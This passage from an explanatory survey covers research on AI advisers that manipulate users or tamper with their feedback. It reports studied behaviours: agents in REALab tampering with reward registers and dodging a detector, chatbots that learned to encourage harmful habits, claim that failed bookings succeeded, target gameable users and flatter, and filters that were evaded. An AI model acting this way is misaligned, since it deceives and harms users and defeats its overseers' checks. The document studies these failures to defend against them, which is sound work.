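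The same flexibility would help the runner. An app that treats her taste as delicate and holds it at its present value will recommend easy runs in March and gains nothing by converting her to intervals. Once the running club has converted her, the app will recommend intervals because her present taste has changed. But it can't distinguish the causes of such a change, so it would also recommend intervals if its own advice had converted her.

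The agent earns less reward by design, since it passes up the 10. Someone must also decide which parts of the state are delicate, which involves a view about which influences are acceptable. The hardest requirement is a good causal model, because beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the quantity in the formula. An interval session changes the runner's fitness, and her fitness affects both her ratings and, over time, her taste. Testing different recommendations cannot separate the direct effect of fitness on later ratings from its effect through taste, so the designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

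In the recommender simulation, where the designers know every rule, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as ordinary, because they thought a service may fairly win loyalty by being good. The incentive had entered through the score that population-based training uses to select recommenders, so they applied the correction there. All three ways of filling in $Z$ reduced the drift in interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Loyalty changed as much as before, as they had intended.

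But interests still drifted, because users in this simulation grow more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat, and accurate ones changed them more. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already live among influences that pull in many directions. But they also note that if the articles that most interest a person, given her present outlook, are ones that radicalise her, a recommender could radicalise her just by serving her interests.

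Stability depends partly on how quickly people recover, as it did for small nudges. Each of these three remedies relies on a fact about users that the remedy itself does not make true.

Some of the remaining influence is welcome, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as sound arguments and evidence. For this reason, Krueger and colleagues often prefer an adviser with no incentive to change people's preferences to one with an incentive to *preserve* them.

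### When the user model has learned how people are influenced

The fixed model removes the incentive only if it describes the user as she was before the adviser influenced her. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and propose training the model on responses to posts that the system offered one at a time. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows how important this condition is, and that the original diagram is the same whether or not it holds.

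They count a system as an agent if changing the effects of its actions would change its policy. To test for this, they add a second layer to the diagram, with one *mechanism* node for each variable. A mechanism is the rule by which a variable depends on its causes. For the recommender, one mechanism is how people's opinions respond to posts, another is how predicted clicks depend on posts, and a third is the recommender's policy. The test is to change a mechanism, let the system retrain, and see whether the policy changes.

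Developers commonly fit a user model to records of what past users clicked. If people had responded to posts differently, the records and the model would differ, and a recommender trained to satisfy the model would learn another policy. The way people are influenced therefore affects the policy indirectly, through the model. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence on the user, although the ordinary diagram of the same design showed none.

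The training app can reproduce the effect exactly. Suppose its makers collect ratings from earlier runners, some of whom did only intervals, and fit a model that predicts stars from the type of session and the number of interval sessions so far. The model has no variable for taste, but it will predict two stars for the first interval session, 4.05 for the fifth and nearly five for the twentieth. An app that maximises these predictions, with a discount rate of 0.9, will value a programme of intervals at 40.8 and one of easy runs at 40, just as it did when it earned real stars. It will therefore recommend intervals to the new runner, even though its reward no longer depends on whether she comes to like them. If the earlier runners' taste had never changed, the model would have predicted two stars for every interval session and the app would have recommended easy runs.

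The objection does not hold if the makers fit the model only to first sessions, before the app had influenced anyone. The model then predicts two stars for intervals, however strongly people react to a course of them. Everitt and colleagues' condition allows this reply, and the path-specific objective makes the same separation explicitly. The drawback is that first sessions contain no information about innocent changes over time, such as a hard session becoming more enjoyable as she gets fitter.

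Kenton and colleagues offer a more general rule, which is that analysts can trust the ordinary diagram only if no mechanism except a decision rule depends on another mechanism. They think this assumption is often reasonable, and leave open whether the analysis can be extended to cases where it fails. They include the user-tampering paper in the work their objection applies to. The objection matters less there, because the danger is that a diagram will miss an incentive, and Kasirzadeh and Evans found one and then observed an algorithm pursuing it.

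Adaptation also may not prove what Kenton and colleagues take it to prove. A recommender that learns from its records that people tire of a topic, and so changes the subject, is adapting to how its recommendations affect them. Their test detects that the system's policy depends on its influence, but one has to examine the policy to tell whether it exploits that influence or avoids it.

Analysts can also miss an incentive by leaving out part of the system. Many reinforcement learners consist of a *critic*, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an *actor*, which picks the action that the critic rates highest. Kenton and colleagues show that it is a mistake to model only the critic as an agent, because the two parts together steer the world towards reward. The critic alone aims only to predict accurately, so an analyst who leaves out the actor would see no incentive to influence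 anything.

For the same reason, they usually treat the training process as the agent rather than the finished policy. A policy that no longer learns cannot adapt, but the process that produced it would have adapted. For the app, that process includes the manager who keeps the best-rated version. If she chooses by the stars that runners actually give, the process can again gain by changing their taste, even if every version earned its own reward from a fixed model.

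## When the user is the source of the reward

A fixed model keeps the user's later ratings out of the adviser's reward, but it goes out of date. Most advisers therefore keep learning from what their users tell them, and the user takes the place of the reward function in a textbook problem. The adviser can flatter, mislead or tire out the user, which it cannot do to a reward function.

### The secure-feedback assumption

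Kumar, Uesato and colleagues point out in *REALab* (2020) that standard reinforcement learning assumes *secure feedback*, meaning the reward the agent observes always equals the true reward. This assumption holds for a simulated maze because the program that computes the reward is outside the maze. Engineers can make the assumption nearly true for a robot by keeping the robot away from the computers that score it.

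Such a separation is impossible for an adviser, because it can help the user only by showing her things, and what it shows her also affects how she rates it. Kumar and colleagues expect tampering to be more likely whenever the feedback comes from something the agent must interact with to do its task. An adviser that has learned to predict how the user will react to a suggestion can use that knowledge to predict what will make her give a high rating. Learning only from old records removes the opportunity to tamper, but the opportunity returns as soon as developers release the new version and collect its ratings.

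A separate assumption is that feedback is *accurate*, meaning that what the user would report if left alone represents what she wants. A runner gives inaccurate feedback if she wants the fitness that hill sessions bring but marks them down out of laziness. If she marks a session up because the app has just praised her, her feedback is no longer secure. Kumar and colleagues keep the accuracy assumption and drop only security, to study tampering by itself.

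### A model in which feedback can go wrong

Their *corrupt feedback MDP* adds a step between what the user would tell the adviser and what the adviser receives. It starts from an ordinary MDP with a *true reward function* $r(s,a)$, which defines how well the agent is doing and which the agent never sees. At each step the agent takes an action $A_t$ and also submits a *query* $K_t$, such as a question to the user. Her uncorrupted answer comes from the *feedback function* $\delta$:

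$$D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$$

The agent receives this answer only after the *corruption function* $c$ has acted on it:

$$\tilde D_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$$

Since $c$ depends on $S_{t+1}$, the state *after* the action, an action can affect the feedback the agent uses to judge that action. Suppose the runner would have given today's session three stars, but the app congratulates her as she finishes and she gives it four. Then $D = 3$ and $\tilde D = 4$.

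A corrupt feedback MDP is a tuple $(\mathcal S, \mathcal A, \mathcal D, \mathcal K, p, f, r, \gamma, c)$. The sets $\mathcal S$, $\mathcal A$, $\mathcal D$ and $\mathcal K$ contain the states, actions, possible answers and possible queries, respectively. The starting states follow the distribution $p$, and $f$ gives the transition probabilities. The tuple doesn't include the feedback function because that function belongs to somebody else.

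In a standard MDP, the reward is both the measure of the agent's performance and its training signal. Kumar and colleagues divide these roles between two people. The *environment designer* sets the task, including the true reward and how feedback can go wrong. The *agent designer* chooses the feedback function and the learning algorithm, and succeeds if the agent earns a high true reward. The agent designer knows the true reward but can't simply pass it on, because any device that reports it to the agent is part of the world and open to influence.

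This separation gives the agent designer options that a standard MDP doesn't show. If star ratings are easy to inflate, the app could ask the runner what she would have chosen to do, or how she would feel about a session it hasn't recommended. But someone has to be able to measure the true reward. The environment designer can compute it in a simulation, while a company with real users usually has only the feedback.

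### The personal assistant

Kumar and colleagues' main example is an automated personal assistant. The state includes the user, and the actions are things like moving the cursor or sending text to a program. The true reward is the user's immediate satisfaction according to her idealised preferences before any manipulation. Corruption is the difference between those preferences and the ones she reports. This difference depends on her state of mind and on biases in the information she has. The assistant may ask her about any action, including ones it has not taken.

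The assistant could get its user dependent on addictive games, which would make her wishes easier to predict and satisfy, and so raise her ratings. Less dramatic actions can also corrupt feedback. If the assistant enlarges the text on her screen, part of the satisfaction survey may be hidden. If it shows her unreliable news, she may approve of decisions that she would reject if she were better informed, but a measure such as her bank balance would be unaffected. How badly an action corrupts feedback can therefore depend on the kind of feedback the designer chose.

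### Moods and lasting changes as movable blocks

*REALab* is a simulated three-dimensional world in which the agent moves around collecting apples. Feedback about the reward is stored in physical objects called *registers*, which the agent can push, carry or throw, and the agent doesn't receive the reward directly.

The main type of register consists of two blocks, a base and an offset block, and its value is the distance between them along one axis. To record a 1, the system places the offset block one unit from the base's original position. If the agent then pushes the offset block five units further, the register reads 6, but the next recording puts the block back and removes the error. If the agent instead moves the base five units the other way, the register also reads 6. The system still places the offset block relative to the base's original position, so every later reading is five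 units too high.

Moving the offset block resembles putting the user in a good mood, which inflates one rating and wears off. Moving the base resembles changing her permanently, for instance by making her a more generous rater. Kumar and colleagues say that registers model lasting changes in preferences as well as errors in reporting them. They argue that altering the process that produces feedback is no different from altering each output, provided the agent observes the same numbers. This is true for the learner but not for the user, whose preferences change in only one of the two cases.

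The blocks are also too simple to represent most changes of taste. As Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, they shift all feedback by the same amount and can't raise it for particular actions, so they can't represent a runner who comes to love intervals and dislike easy runs. The agent can also collect apples without touching a register, whereas an assistant has to deal with its user. In some experiments, the researchers had to move the registers closer before the agent discovered that it could tamper. They recommend REALab as a test that can show that an agent is unsafe to deploy but not that it is safe, because an agent that doesn't tamper there may still tamper with people.

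### Asking about an action the adviser did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a learning method for this setting that uses *approval*, a score for how much the user wants the adviser to take a given action, all things considered. Because approval is supposed to cover later consequences, the adviser can maximise it one step at a time, with a discount rate of 0.

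A short horizon isn't enough. For example, an app might give a runner either an honest comment or flattery after each run. Her real approval is 1 for honesty and 0 for flattery, but flattery lifts her mood, which adds 10 to whatever rating she gives next. (The numbers come from an abstract two-action example by Uesato and colleagues.) If the app asks her to rate each comment just after giving it, it records 1 for honesty and 10 for flattery, so it learns to flatter.

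Asking for approval *before* acting would solve this, but the app would have to wait for her every time. *Decoupled approval* gets a similar result without the wait:

1. The adviser draws an action $a$ from its policy and carries it out.
2. It draws a second action $k$ from the same policy, independently of the first.
3. It asks the user how much she approves of $k$.
4. It uses her answer to update its policy on $k$ only, and learns nothing about $a$.

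With honesty and flattery equally likely, the app receives these answers:

| What the app did | Asks about honesty | Asks about flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Honest comment | 1 | 0 |
| Flattery | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

Both averages are 5 too high, so the difference between them is the true difference of 1. Flattery still inflates the answers, but it inflates the answers about honesty by the same amount.

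In the version based on *policy gradients*, the policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and after each answer $\tilde d$ the adviser changes them by

$$\alpha\, \tilde d\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

which makes $k$ more likely in proportion to its score. Suppose corruption adds an amount $c_{s'}$ that depends on the resulting state but not on the query. The expected update, leaving out the step size $\alpha$, then splits into two parts:

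$$\mathbb E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb E[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

The split is possible because the query is independent of the action that caused the corruption. The last factor is zero for any policy because the query probabilities sum to 1, so making some queries more likely makes others less likely. The remaining term is the update the adviser would make with uncorrupted answers.

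In the example, let a single parameter control the probability of honesty. At even odds, the gradient is +0.5 for a question about honesty and −0.5 for one about flattery. Averaging the four equally likely cases gives

$$\tfrac14\,(1 \times 0.5 - 0 \times 0.5 + 11 \times 0.5 - 10 \times 0.5) = 0.25$$

Uncorrupted answers would also give 0.25, while the app that asks about its latest action gets −2.25 and moves towards flattery.

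The cancellation holds only on average. The two large terms are +5.5 and −5, so individual updates vary by far more than the 0.25 the app is trying to detect. At even odds, it would take nearly 900 answers for the average to be two standard errors above zero, which is more than five years at three runs a week. Noise-reduction techniques would shorten this, but an adviser with many users is much better placed than one with a single runner.

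#### A hidden correlation

Uesato and colleagues also built a Q-learning version and found that drawing the action and the query independently was not enough. When the app's estimates favour flattery, it mostly flatters and mostly asks about flattery, so most of the inflated answers are about flattery. When the estimates shift to favour honesty, the inflation stops just as the app begins asking about honesty, and its estimate for honesty drops. The two draws are independent at any given moment but correlated over the course of training, because both follow the same changing policy.

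The remedy is to give more weight to answers about actions the adviser seldom asks about. The corrected learner favoured the desired action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs of the two-action example. The uncorrected learner did so in 15 runs, and ordinary approval learning did so in none.

#### What happened in REALab

Uesato and colleagues then trained neural-network agents in REALab. Small apples were worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode. A network trained beforehand on secure rewards stood in for a well-informed supervisor and provided the approval. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

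| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

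The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks, so its 6% rate is roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate.

Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from approval with a short horizon. Agents trained this way collected apples as intended and tampered only when their route took them past a register. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. This incidental tampering matters most for an adviser, because every recommendation brings the adviser into contact with the person who rates it.

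The penalty for detected tampering failed. The researchers trained a detector that caught all the tampering by an ordinary agent, and they ended the episode whenever it fired. A new agent trained with this penalty learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

#### Where the cancellation fails

The proof requires corruption to add the same amount to every answer. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. The proof fails for what they call *self-aggrandizing* actions, which raise the feedback specifically for questions about those actions.

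If the standard is the runner's March taste, interval training is such an action, because converting her raises her rating of intervals from two stars to five and lowers her rating of easy runs from four to three. Asking about a session the app didn't recommend makes no difference, because she now prefers intervals whatever she ran today. A decoupled app doesn't plan to convert her, and before she converts, her answers favour easy runs. But if it tries intervals one time in ten and each interval session has a one-in-four chance of converting her, she will convert after 40 sessions on average. From then on, the app will learn from her answers to recommend intervals.

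The star scale can also break the assumption. If a good mood adds two stars, sessions that would honestly be rated two and four get four and five, because the scale stops at five. If the mood adds three stars, both sessions get five, and the app can't learn from the ratings which was better.

The method also relies on difficult judgements by the user. She has to judge sessions she did not do, and her approval must take account of consequences that may be months away. The guarantee depends on the quality of those judgements. The method makes the adviser indifferent to corruption but does not make it avoid corruption, so an app will still flatter her if she sincerely approves of flattery.

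### Language models trained on users' approval

Chatbots advise very large numbers of people, and a thumbs-up button gives their makers free feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to test what a language model learns from such feedback.

They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round the model held a batch of short conversations while another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, retrained the model on them and repeated the process. There were four kinds of conversation:

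| Situation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes a harmful habit to a therapy chatbot | Support for the habit | To encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails out of sight | No mention of the error | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | The user does it and enjoys it at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
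| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The starting model did almost none of this, apart from some cases in the third situation and a good deal of agreement in the fourth. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although it could arise only through chance variation in the replies. Three sizes of another model, Gemma-2, also became more harmful.

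The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so a short horizon gives no protection when the reward for pleasing the user arrives immediately. Training over up to ten turns was no more harmful, which Williams and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

#### Singling out susceptible users

It was unrealistic to assume that everybody in the therapy setting rewards bad advice, so the researchers divided the users into a "gameable" group who rewarded it and a group who didn't. The chatbot could read notes that hinted at each user's character, such as a tendency to depend on the chatbot or to make up their own mind. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give harmful replies to them and appropriate replies to the rest.

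An invented set of ratings shows how giving harmful advice only to gameable users can raise the average rating. Suppose gameable users rate harmful advice 9 and sound advice 4, while everyone else rates harmful advice 2 and sound advice 7. If 2% of users are gameable, the average is 6.94 when everyone gets sound advice and 2.14 when everyone gets harmful advice. When only the gameable users get harmful advice and everyone else gets sound advice, the average is 7.04, so a company watching it would see a slight improvement over giving everyone sound advice.

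The model learned to identify gameable users without being told who they were. When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, it learned to use the colour. When the opening messages were identical and users differed only in how they responded, it used their responses to tell them apart, but made many mistakes. In that test, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. Half the users in these follow-up tests were gameable, which makes harmful behaviour easier for the model to discover than when only 2% are.

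In the adherence models, an adviser that learned how each person responds could give better advice. When users supply the reward, the same ability lets the model identify the people whose approval is the least reliable sign of good advice.

#### Remedies that backfired

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but even when these made up to three quarters of it, harmful behaviour fell only a little in the therapy setting. The model did score better on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. But even before the safety examples were added, those tests had often detected little change in the harmful models, and none in the model trained with 2% gameable users.

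They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from claiming that bookings had succeeded to discouraging the user from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The filter let these conversations through even though the researchers had told it explicitly that hiding an error from the user was deceptive. The REALab agent that moved its blocks a little at a time had also evaded its detector. In both cases the detector penalised only the tampering it recognised, so training favoured other kinds.

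Asking the model to write out its reasoning was also an unreliable check. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good, and Williams and colleagues caution that it may not reflect how the model actually arrives at a reply.

#### How far this applies to real users

The simulated users behaved as instructed, the booking tool always failed, and harmful choices in the third situation always turned out well at first. Williams and colleagues accept that this setup is artificial and claim only that such behaviour *can* emerge from plausible feedback. They point to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing real evaluators of wrong answers. Those evaluators were harder to exploit than users because the models knew nothing about them individually.

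A case with real users followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively agreeable. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included other changes, and OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The episode therefore doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. Trials with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. Users in a trial can thus like a model that its maker later judges to be bad for them.

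Leaving users' ratings out of training does not fully remove the problem. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, describes *in-context reward hacking*, in which a language model uses repeated feedback to optimize a measure of success and causes harmful side effects, without any further training. In one experiment, GPT-4 revised its Twitter posts over several rounds, and they became more engaging but also more toxic, even when it was instructed to avoid toxic posts.

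### Flattering a user and changing her

Williams and colleagues call what their models did *feedback gaming*, and avoid the word "tampering" because it suggests deeper and more lasting changes in the user. They draw on a distinction between exploiting a flaw in the process that produces the reward and modifying that process. They add that the same mathematics can describe their results as either gaming or tampering.

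Ratings given after the adviser's immediate effect has worn off distinguish flattery from a change in taste. If the runner gives a session four stars just after the app has praised her but three the next morning, the app has flattered her. Her taste has changed if she gives intervals five stars a month after deleting the app. The false booking confirmation gives the user a false belief without changing what she wants, so she will correct her rating when she arrives at the airport and learns she has no booking.

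These cases need different designs. Designers can deal with flattery by collecting ratings later or decoupling them from the latest action. To deal with lies, they need to check the adviser's claims against something it does not control, such as the airline's record of the booking. Neither approach helps when the adviser has lastingly changed the user's preferences, because the user will still have the new preference when the adviser asks again.

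### Did she have preferences before the manipulation?

The personal assistant's true reward refers to what the user wanted before any manipulation. This assumes that she had settled preferences then, although Kumar and colleagues cite a large literature on how easily people's stated preferences shift. For example, a runner who has never tried intervals has no real preference about them, so the two stars she gave them in March may be little more than a guess. People may have no uninfluenced preferences about many of the things they take advice on.

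Where earlier preferences exist, they may be worse than the later ones. Suppose a smoker who already wants to keep smoking asks a chatbot for permission, and it persuades him to quit. A rule that treats every change of preference as corruption would count this good advice as tampering. Kumar and colleagues can answer that their standard is the user's *idealised* preferences, and that honest persuasion is not manipulation. But the designer then has to decide what an idealised smoker would want and which kinds of persuasion are honest, and the model takes both answers as given.

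The formalism can't determine whether the converted runner's ratings are corrupt, because two descriptions fit the same data. When she gives intervals five stars, the designer can set $\delta = 5$ with no corruption, or $\delta = 2$ with a corruption of 3. The app observes a five in either case, so no amount of feedback can show which description is right. Her June ratings count as corrupt only if the designer has already decided to serve her March taste. In some cases this choice doesn't matter. For example, a user who wrongly believes she has a ticket is worse off by both her old preferences and her new ones.

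## Whose preferences count when preferences change

The designer has to decide whether to serve the runner's March taste or her June one. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what an adviser would do under each way of making that decision. In their opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food, so the assistant cannot obey both her earlier and later instructions.

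### A model with several reward functions

A *dynamic-reward MDP* is a tuple $(\mathcal S, \Theta, \mathcal A, \mathcal T, \{R_\theta\})$, where $\mathcal S$ is the set of states, $\mathcal A$ is the set of actions, and $\Theta$ is the set of the user's possible preference states. Each preference state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s,a,s')$. The transition function $\mathcal T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ gives the joint probability of the next state and the next preference state, so an action can change both. An ordinary MDP is the special case with only one $\theta$.

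Carroll and colleagues use $\theta$ for anything about a person that affects how she evaluates an action, including her beliefs and moods. They define it this broadly because current methods for learning a reward function from feedback can't separate these influences from the preferences themselves. Someone who turns down breakfast because she has just eaten may therefore appear to have a new reward function, although few people would say her values had changed.

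In an ordinary MDP, each course of events, or *trajectory*, has a single total reward. In a dynamic-reward MDP, each step has as many values as there are reward functions. The designer can score Tuesday's session by what the runner wants on Tuesday, by what she wanted in March, or by preferences that she might have acquired but never did. A policy is *optimal with respect to* $\theta$ if it maximises

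$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. If one policy is optimal with respect to every preference state the user could reach, it is natural to call it optimal for the whole problem. If no policy is, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*, and the model does not determine what the adviser should do.

To get an answer, the designer has to add a function $U(\xi)$ that gives each trajectory $\xi$ a single score. Carroll and colleagues prove that any such choice turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP, although its state may have to include the entire history. Standard algorithms can then be used to search for the policy that is best under $U$, but they don't determine which $U$ to use.

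### Ten weeks of steady running or racing

A simplified version of the runner's case shows how much depends on $U$. She now chooses between steady running and racing, always follows the app's advice, and changes permanently after one week of racing. Her preferences are:

| | Value of a week of steady running | Value of a week of racing |
|---|---|---|
| Before her first week of racing | 1 | 0 |
| After it | 0 | 2 |

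Over ten weeks without discounting, the app could recommend steady running throughout or racing throughout:

| Standard | Steady running | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Her preferences in each week | 10 | 18 |
| Her initial preferences | 10 | 0 |
| Her final preferences | 10 | 20 |

Steady running scores 10 in every row because her preferences never change if she keeps to it. By her preferences at the time, racing is worth 0 in the first week and 2 in each of the other nine. By her initial preferences it is worth 0 in all ten weeks, and by her final preferences it is worth 2 in every week, including the first. The table leaves out how the racer she would have become would value ten weeks of steady running, which is at 0. Steady running is best by one set of reachable preferences and racing is best by the other, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

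An adviser that looks one week ahead compares 1 with 0 and recommends steady running. Over two weeks the options tie, and from three weeks on racing scores higher by the preferences she has at each moment. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a user with two preference states and an irreversible change between them. If the long-run average reward the user could get is higher after the change than without it, as it is here (2 against 1), an adviser with a long enough horizon will cause the change.

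A short horizon protects her only as long as the first step towards racing is unpleasant. Suppose her first week of racing is worth 1.5 because it is new. The same short-sighted adviser compares 1.5 with 1 and recommends racing. The next week she is a racer, and it recommends racing again, so it has changed her without aiming to. If she enjoyed only the novelty, the ten weeks of racing are worth 1.5 by her initial preferences, against 10 for steady running. If she had a lasting liking for racing all along, the ten weeks are worth 15 by those preferences, and her initial, current and final preferences all favour racing. The adviser treats both cases alike because they differ only in the later weeks, which it ignores.

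### Eight ways to choose

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The last column shows what the app would recommend to the runner under each one, using the original numbers and assuming she would have kept running steadily without the app.

| Objective | How it judges the ten weeks | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each week by her preferences in that week | Racing |
| Final reward | Every week by her preferences at the end | Racing |
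| Initial reward | Every week by her preferences at the start | Steady running |
| Natural shifts reward | Each week by the preferences she would have had without the app | Steady running |
| Constrained real-time reward | Like real-time reward, but the app must leave her preferences as they would have been without it | Steady running |
| Myopic reward | Only the current week, by her present preferences | Steady running |
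| Privileged reward | Every week by one set of preferences that the designer has chosen | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | The result must be no worse than without the app by any preferences she could reach | Steady running |

Five of the eight objectives leave the runner as she was, but the split differs in other examples. In one, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who does not want to see them but would want them constantly if he became a believer. Bob rates the first one at −100 and later ones at 100, so showing them produces a net gain in real-time reward after three steps. Final reward favours converting him even if there is only one step, because it does not count his earlier preferences. Under initial reward, the system will not convert Bob if he starts as a sceptic. But if he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will show him conspiracy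 theories for ever and draw him back in if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*.

Serving someone's initial preferences can also mean changing those preferences. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. Once he becomes one, he hates it. Judged by his initial preferences, his assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would then rate every step at −10. Optimising the natural shifts reward leads to the same policy, because without the assistant he would have stayed ambitious. Under the narrower definition of an incentive from Everitt and colleagues, the change in his preferences would be a side effect. Under the definition from Carroll and colleagues, there is an incentive to influence whenever every optimal policy leaves the user's preferences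 different from what they would have been without the assistant. This definition reveals less about what the assistant is aiming at, but it covers the harm done to the poet.

In a third example, a misleading headline gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later. Myopic reward, initial reward and natural shifts reward all favour misleading her, the last two because they keep using the preferences of a user who has not become disillusioned. Real-time reward favours honest headlines until the last step, when there is no later trust to lose.

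#### Requiring every self to agree

The most cautious proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy $\pi$ only if it is *unambiguously desirable*, meaning that

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \ge \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

where $\mathrm{EU}_\theta$ is the expected total reward by the preferences $\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that is *Pareto efficient*, so that no other would be better by some preferences and at least as good by the rest. For the runner, every week of racing costs 1 by her initial preferences, so the app can only leave her alone.

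Kanwal and Tran go too far in concluding from ParetoUD that robustness alone reduces alignment to triviality, because ParetoUD permits action in some problems. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Taylor can't decide whether to be a cook or a teacher, and every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD allows the assistant to encourage either career, although it doesn't determine which.

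Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that the user will be content. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, and he then drinks two. ParetoUD recommends this, because two units are better than one by each of the preferences Charlie could have. But with his new target and anxiety, Charlie rates his situation at −5, down from −1. The condition compares outcomes by each standard separately and doesn't consider how satisfied he will be by the standard he ends up with.

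#### Identical mathematics, opposite intuitions

In a second example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she is energised she will be glad of it, and will want to be nudged whenever she is tired. Every number and transition probability is the same as in the conspiracy example with Bob. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but a function $U$ that depends only on the mathematical structure must give the same result in both cases.

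One reply is that the model leaves out whatever distinguishes the cases, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are false, and that the designer should add it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on the model being incomplete, but doubt that anyone could list every relevant fact for an adviser on all kinds of subjects. The reply still seems useful for narrow advisers. Someone building a training app could list the few kinds of persuasion it may not use, though making the list would require judging which influence is legitimate.

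#### Can satisfaction at each moment be the standard?

A defender of real-time reward could say that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a believer. This holds only if satisfaction at different times can be added up and a 2 from the racer represents twice as much satisfaction as a 1 from the steady runner. Each self also has a reason to exaggerate. The steady runner could rate her first week of racing at −10, which would bring the total for racing down to 8 and make steady running the better choice. The racer could reply by valuing racing at 3 a week, for a total of 17, and the two could continue like this indefinitely.

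Maximising real-time reward can even mean rejecting a policy that all of the user's selves prefer, as Carroll and colleagues point out. In the earlier example, flattery added 10 to the runner's next rating. Suppose it instead added 10 to all her later ratings. She would still prefer honest comments to flattery, both before and after the change. But one flattering comment followed by nine honest ones gives a total real-time reward of 99, compared with 10 for honest comments throughout, only because the flattery raised her later ratings.

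These are toy problems, and Carroll and colleagues use their own judgement to label the resulting policies as desirable or undesirable. The examples prove that each objective can go wrong, either by permitting influence that many people would object to or by allowing almost no influence, but they don't show how often this would happen in practice. It is still possible to help someone whose preferences are changing, despite these failures. People do this for friends and children, usually in acceptable ways, without a theory of what is optimal.

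### What familiar training methods already assume

The way a developer collects feedback usually determines whose preferences count, even if she has never considered the question. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise total clicks are closest to real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The same would be true of chatbots if developers trained them over whole conversations on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every reply.

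If the developer instead learns a model of the user's preferences once and then optimises against it for a long time, her objective is close to initial reward. The fixed user model in the runner's app was an example. Inverse reinforcement learning is usually another, provided that giving demonstrations doesn't change the user's preferences. Natural shifts reward resembles the method of Farquhar and colleagues when they fill in the delicate state from a trustworthy reference policy.

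Most makers of language models use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues interpret this method in two ways. If each word counts as a step, it resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading all of it, when it may already have persuaded them. If each reply in a conversation counts as a step, it resembles myopic reward, because training rewards each reply separately. Under the first interpretation, one would expect training to produce flattery and false confidence.

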